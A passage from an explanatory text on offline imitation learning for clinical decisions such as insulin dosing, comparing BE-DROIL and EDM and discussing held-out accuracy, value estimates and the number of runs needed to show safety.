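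Agrawal, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Balance Equation-based Distributionally Robust Offline Imitation Learning*, use demonstrations from one environment to train policies for others that differ from it by a limited amount. They prove that if the next-state probabilities for every state-action pair change by a total variation distance of at most ρ, the expert's discounted visit frequencies change by at most ρ/(1 − γ). In the insulin example with γ = 0.98, a change of 0.001 per step can shift the frequencies by up to 5 per cent. At ρ = 0.02 the bound reaches 1 and no longer limits the change.

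BE-DROIL looks for the policy with the smallest copying error in the worst environment within the limit. To do this, it gives more weight to recorded transitions that would lead to larger copying errors if they became more common. Reweighting adds no new records, so if a new insulin preparation brings patients into glucose bands that no demonstration contains, BE-DROIL has no example of what the clinicians would do there.

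The researchers changed the simulated robots' gravity, joints, friction or motor strength after training and ran each policy 100 times. Cloning's performance fell sharply, but BE-DROIL kept most of its performance on Hopper, Ant and Walker2d, and did better than an earlier robust version of cloning. On HalfCheetah, the earlier method performed better when damping and friction increased.

The comparison also tested another way to choose settings without running candidates on the target task. The researchers tuned BE-DROIL on Ant and used the same settings for the other three robots, while the earlier method used separate settings for each. According to Agrawal and colleagues, small adjustments largely removed BE-DROIL's disadvantage on HalfCheetah. Settings from one task can work well on another, but the user may have to run the policy to discover an exception. The equivalent for a hospital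 would be to tune on simulated patients without knowing whether real patients would respond similarly.

### Held-out accuracy on medical records

For real patients, researchers usually cannot run the candidates at all. Jarrett and colleagues also tested EDM on MIMIC-III, a database of intensive care records. They used 5,833 patients who had received antibiotics or mechanical ventilation, described by 28 measurements such as heart rate and blood pressure. In each of ten rounds, they trained on 4,666 patients and compared the policy's daily choices with the doctors' choices for the other 1,167:

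| Decision | Random choice | Cloning | EDM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ventilation or not | 50% | 86% | 89% |
| Ventilation, antibiotics, both or neither | 25% | 70% | 72% |

These figures measure only agreement with doctors. At 89 per cent agreement, if disagreements were independent from day to day, EDM would agree with the doctors on every day of a 20-day stay in only 10 per cent of cases. With four options, it would do so in about one case in 700. The records don't show whether patients would have done better or worse with EDM's choice when it differed from the doctors'.

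Accuracy can also rank policies wrongly. For example, one insulin policy might differ from the clinicians in 5 per cent of decisions, all of them cases where holding and raising the dose are about equally good. Another might differ in only 1 per cent, but in those cases it stops the infusion of a patient with very high glucose. The second policy scores higher on held-out accuracy, at 99 per cent against 95. Weighting errors by the harm they cause would avoid this, but someone would have to supply the weights.

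Value estimates do take consequences into account. In Smith and colleagues' test of the weighted cloning term, the version of ILBRL with the higher offline estimates also had the higher real scores. This evidence is encouraging but limited, because the test compared two versions of one algorithm and the estimator had plentiful expert data. If the clinicians never stopped the infusion at very high glucose, the estimate for the second insulin policy would depend on extrapolation.

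A hospital can check a candidate policy without rewards or a value estimate by finding the action it would take in each recorded state and counting how often the dataset contains that action in similar states. A policy that often chooses actions never recorded in similar states is a poor candidate, even if its accuracy or estimated value is high. The check covers only recorded states, so it can miss problems in other states the policy would reach if it were run.

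### What a simulator cannot show about safety

As with Abbeel and Ng's test, an average score can hide dangerous failures. A robot with a score of 65 might move steadily but slowly in every run, or perform perfectly in two thirds of its runs and fall over almost immediately in the rest.

Showing that accidents are rare takes many more runs than a typical experiment contains. If a policy completes 30 independent runs without an accident, its true accident rate could still be as high as 9.5 per cent, at the 95 per cent confidence level. After 300 accident-free runs, the upper limit is 1 per cent. To show that fewer than one insulin episode in 1,000 ends in severe harm, a hospital would need about 3,000 episodes with no severe harm.

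A simulator can provide that many runs without harming anyone, but the limit then applies only to the simulated patients. Tests that change the physics, as those of BE-DROIL did, cover only the changes the researchers thought of. Agrawal and colleagues warn that their method may fail when changes are extreme or fall outside its assumptions, and that it can copy unsafe behaviour from the demonstrations. They recommend safety audits, monitoring for changes in the environment, and human oversight when such a policy is in use.
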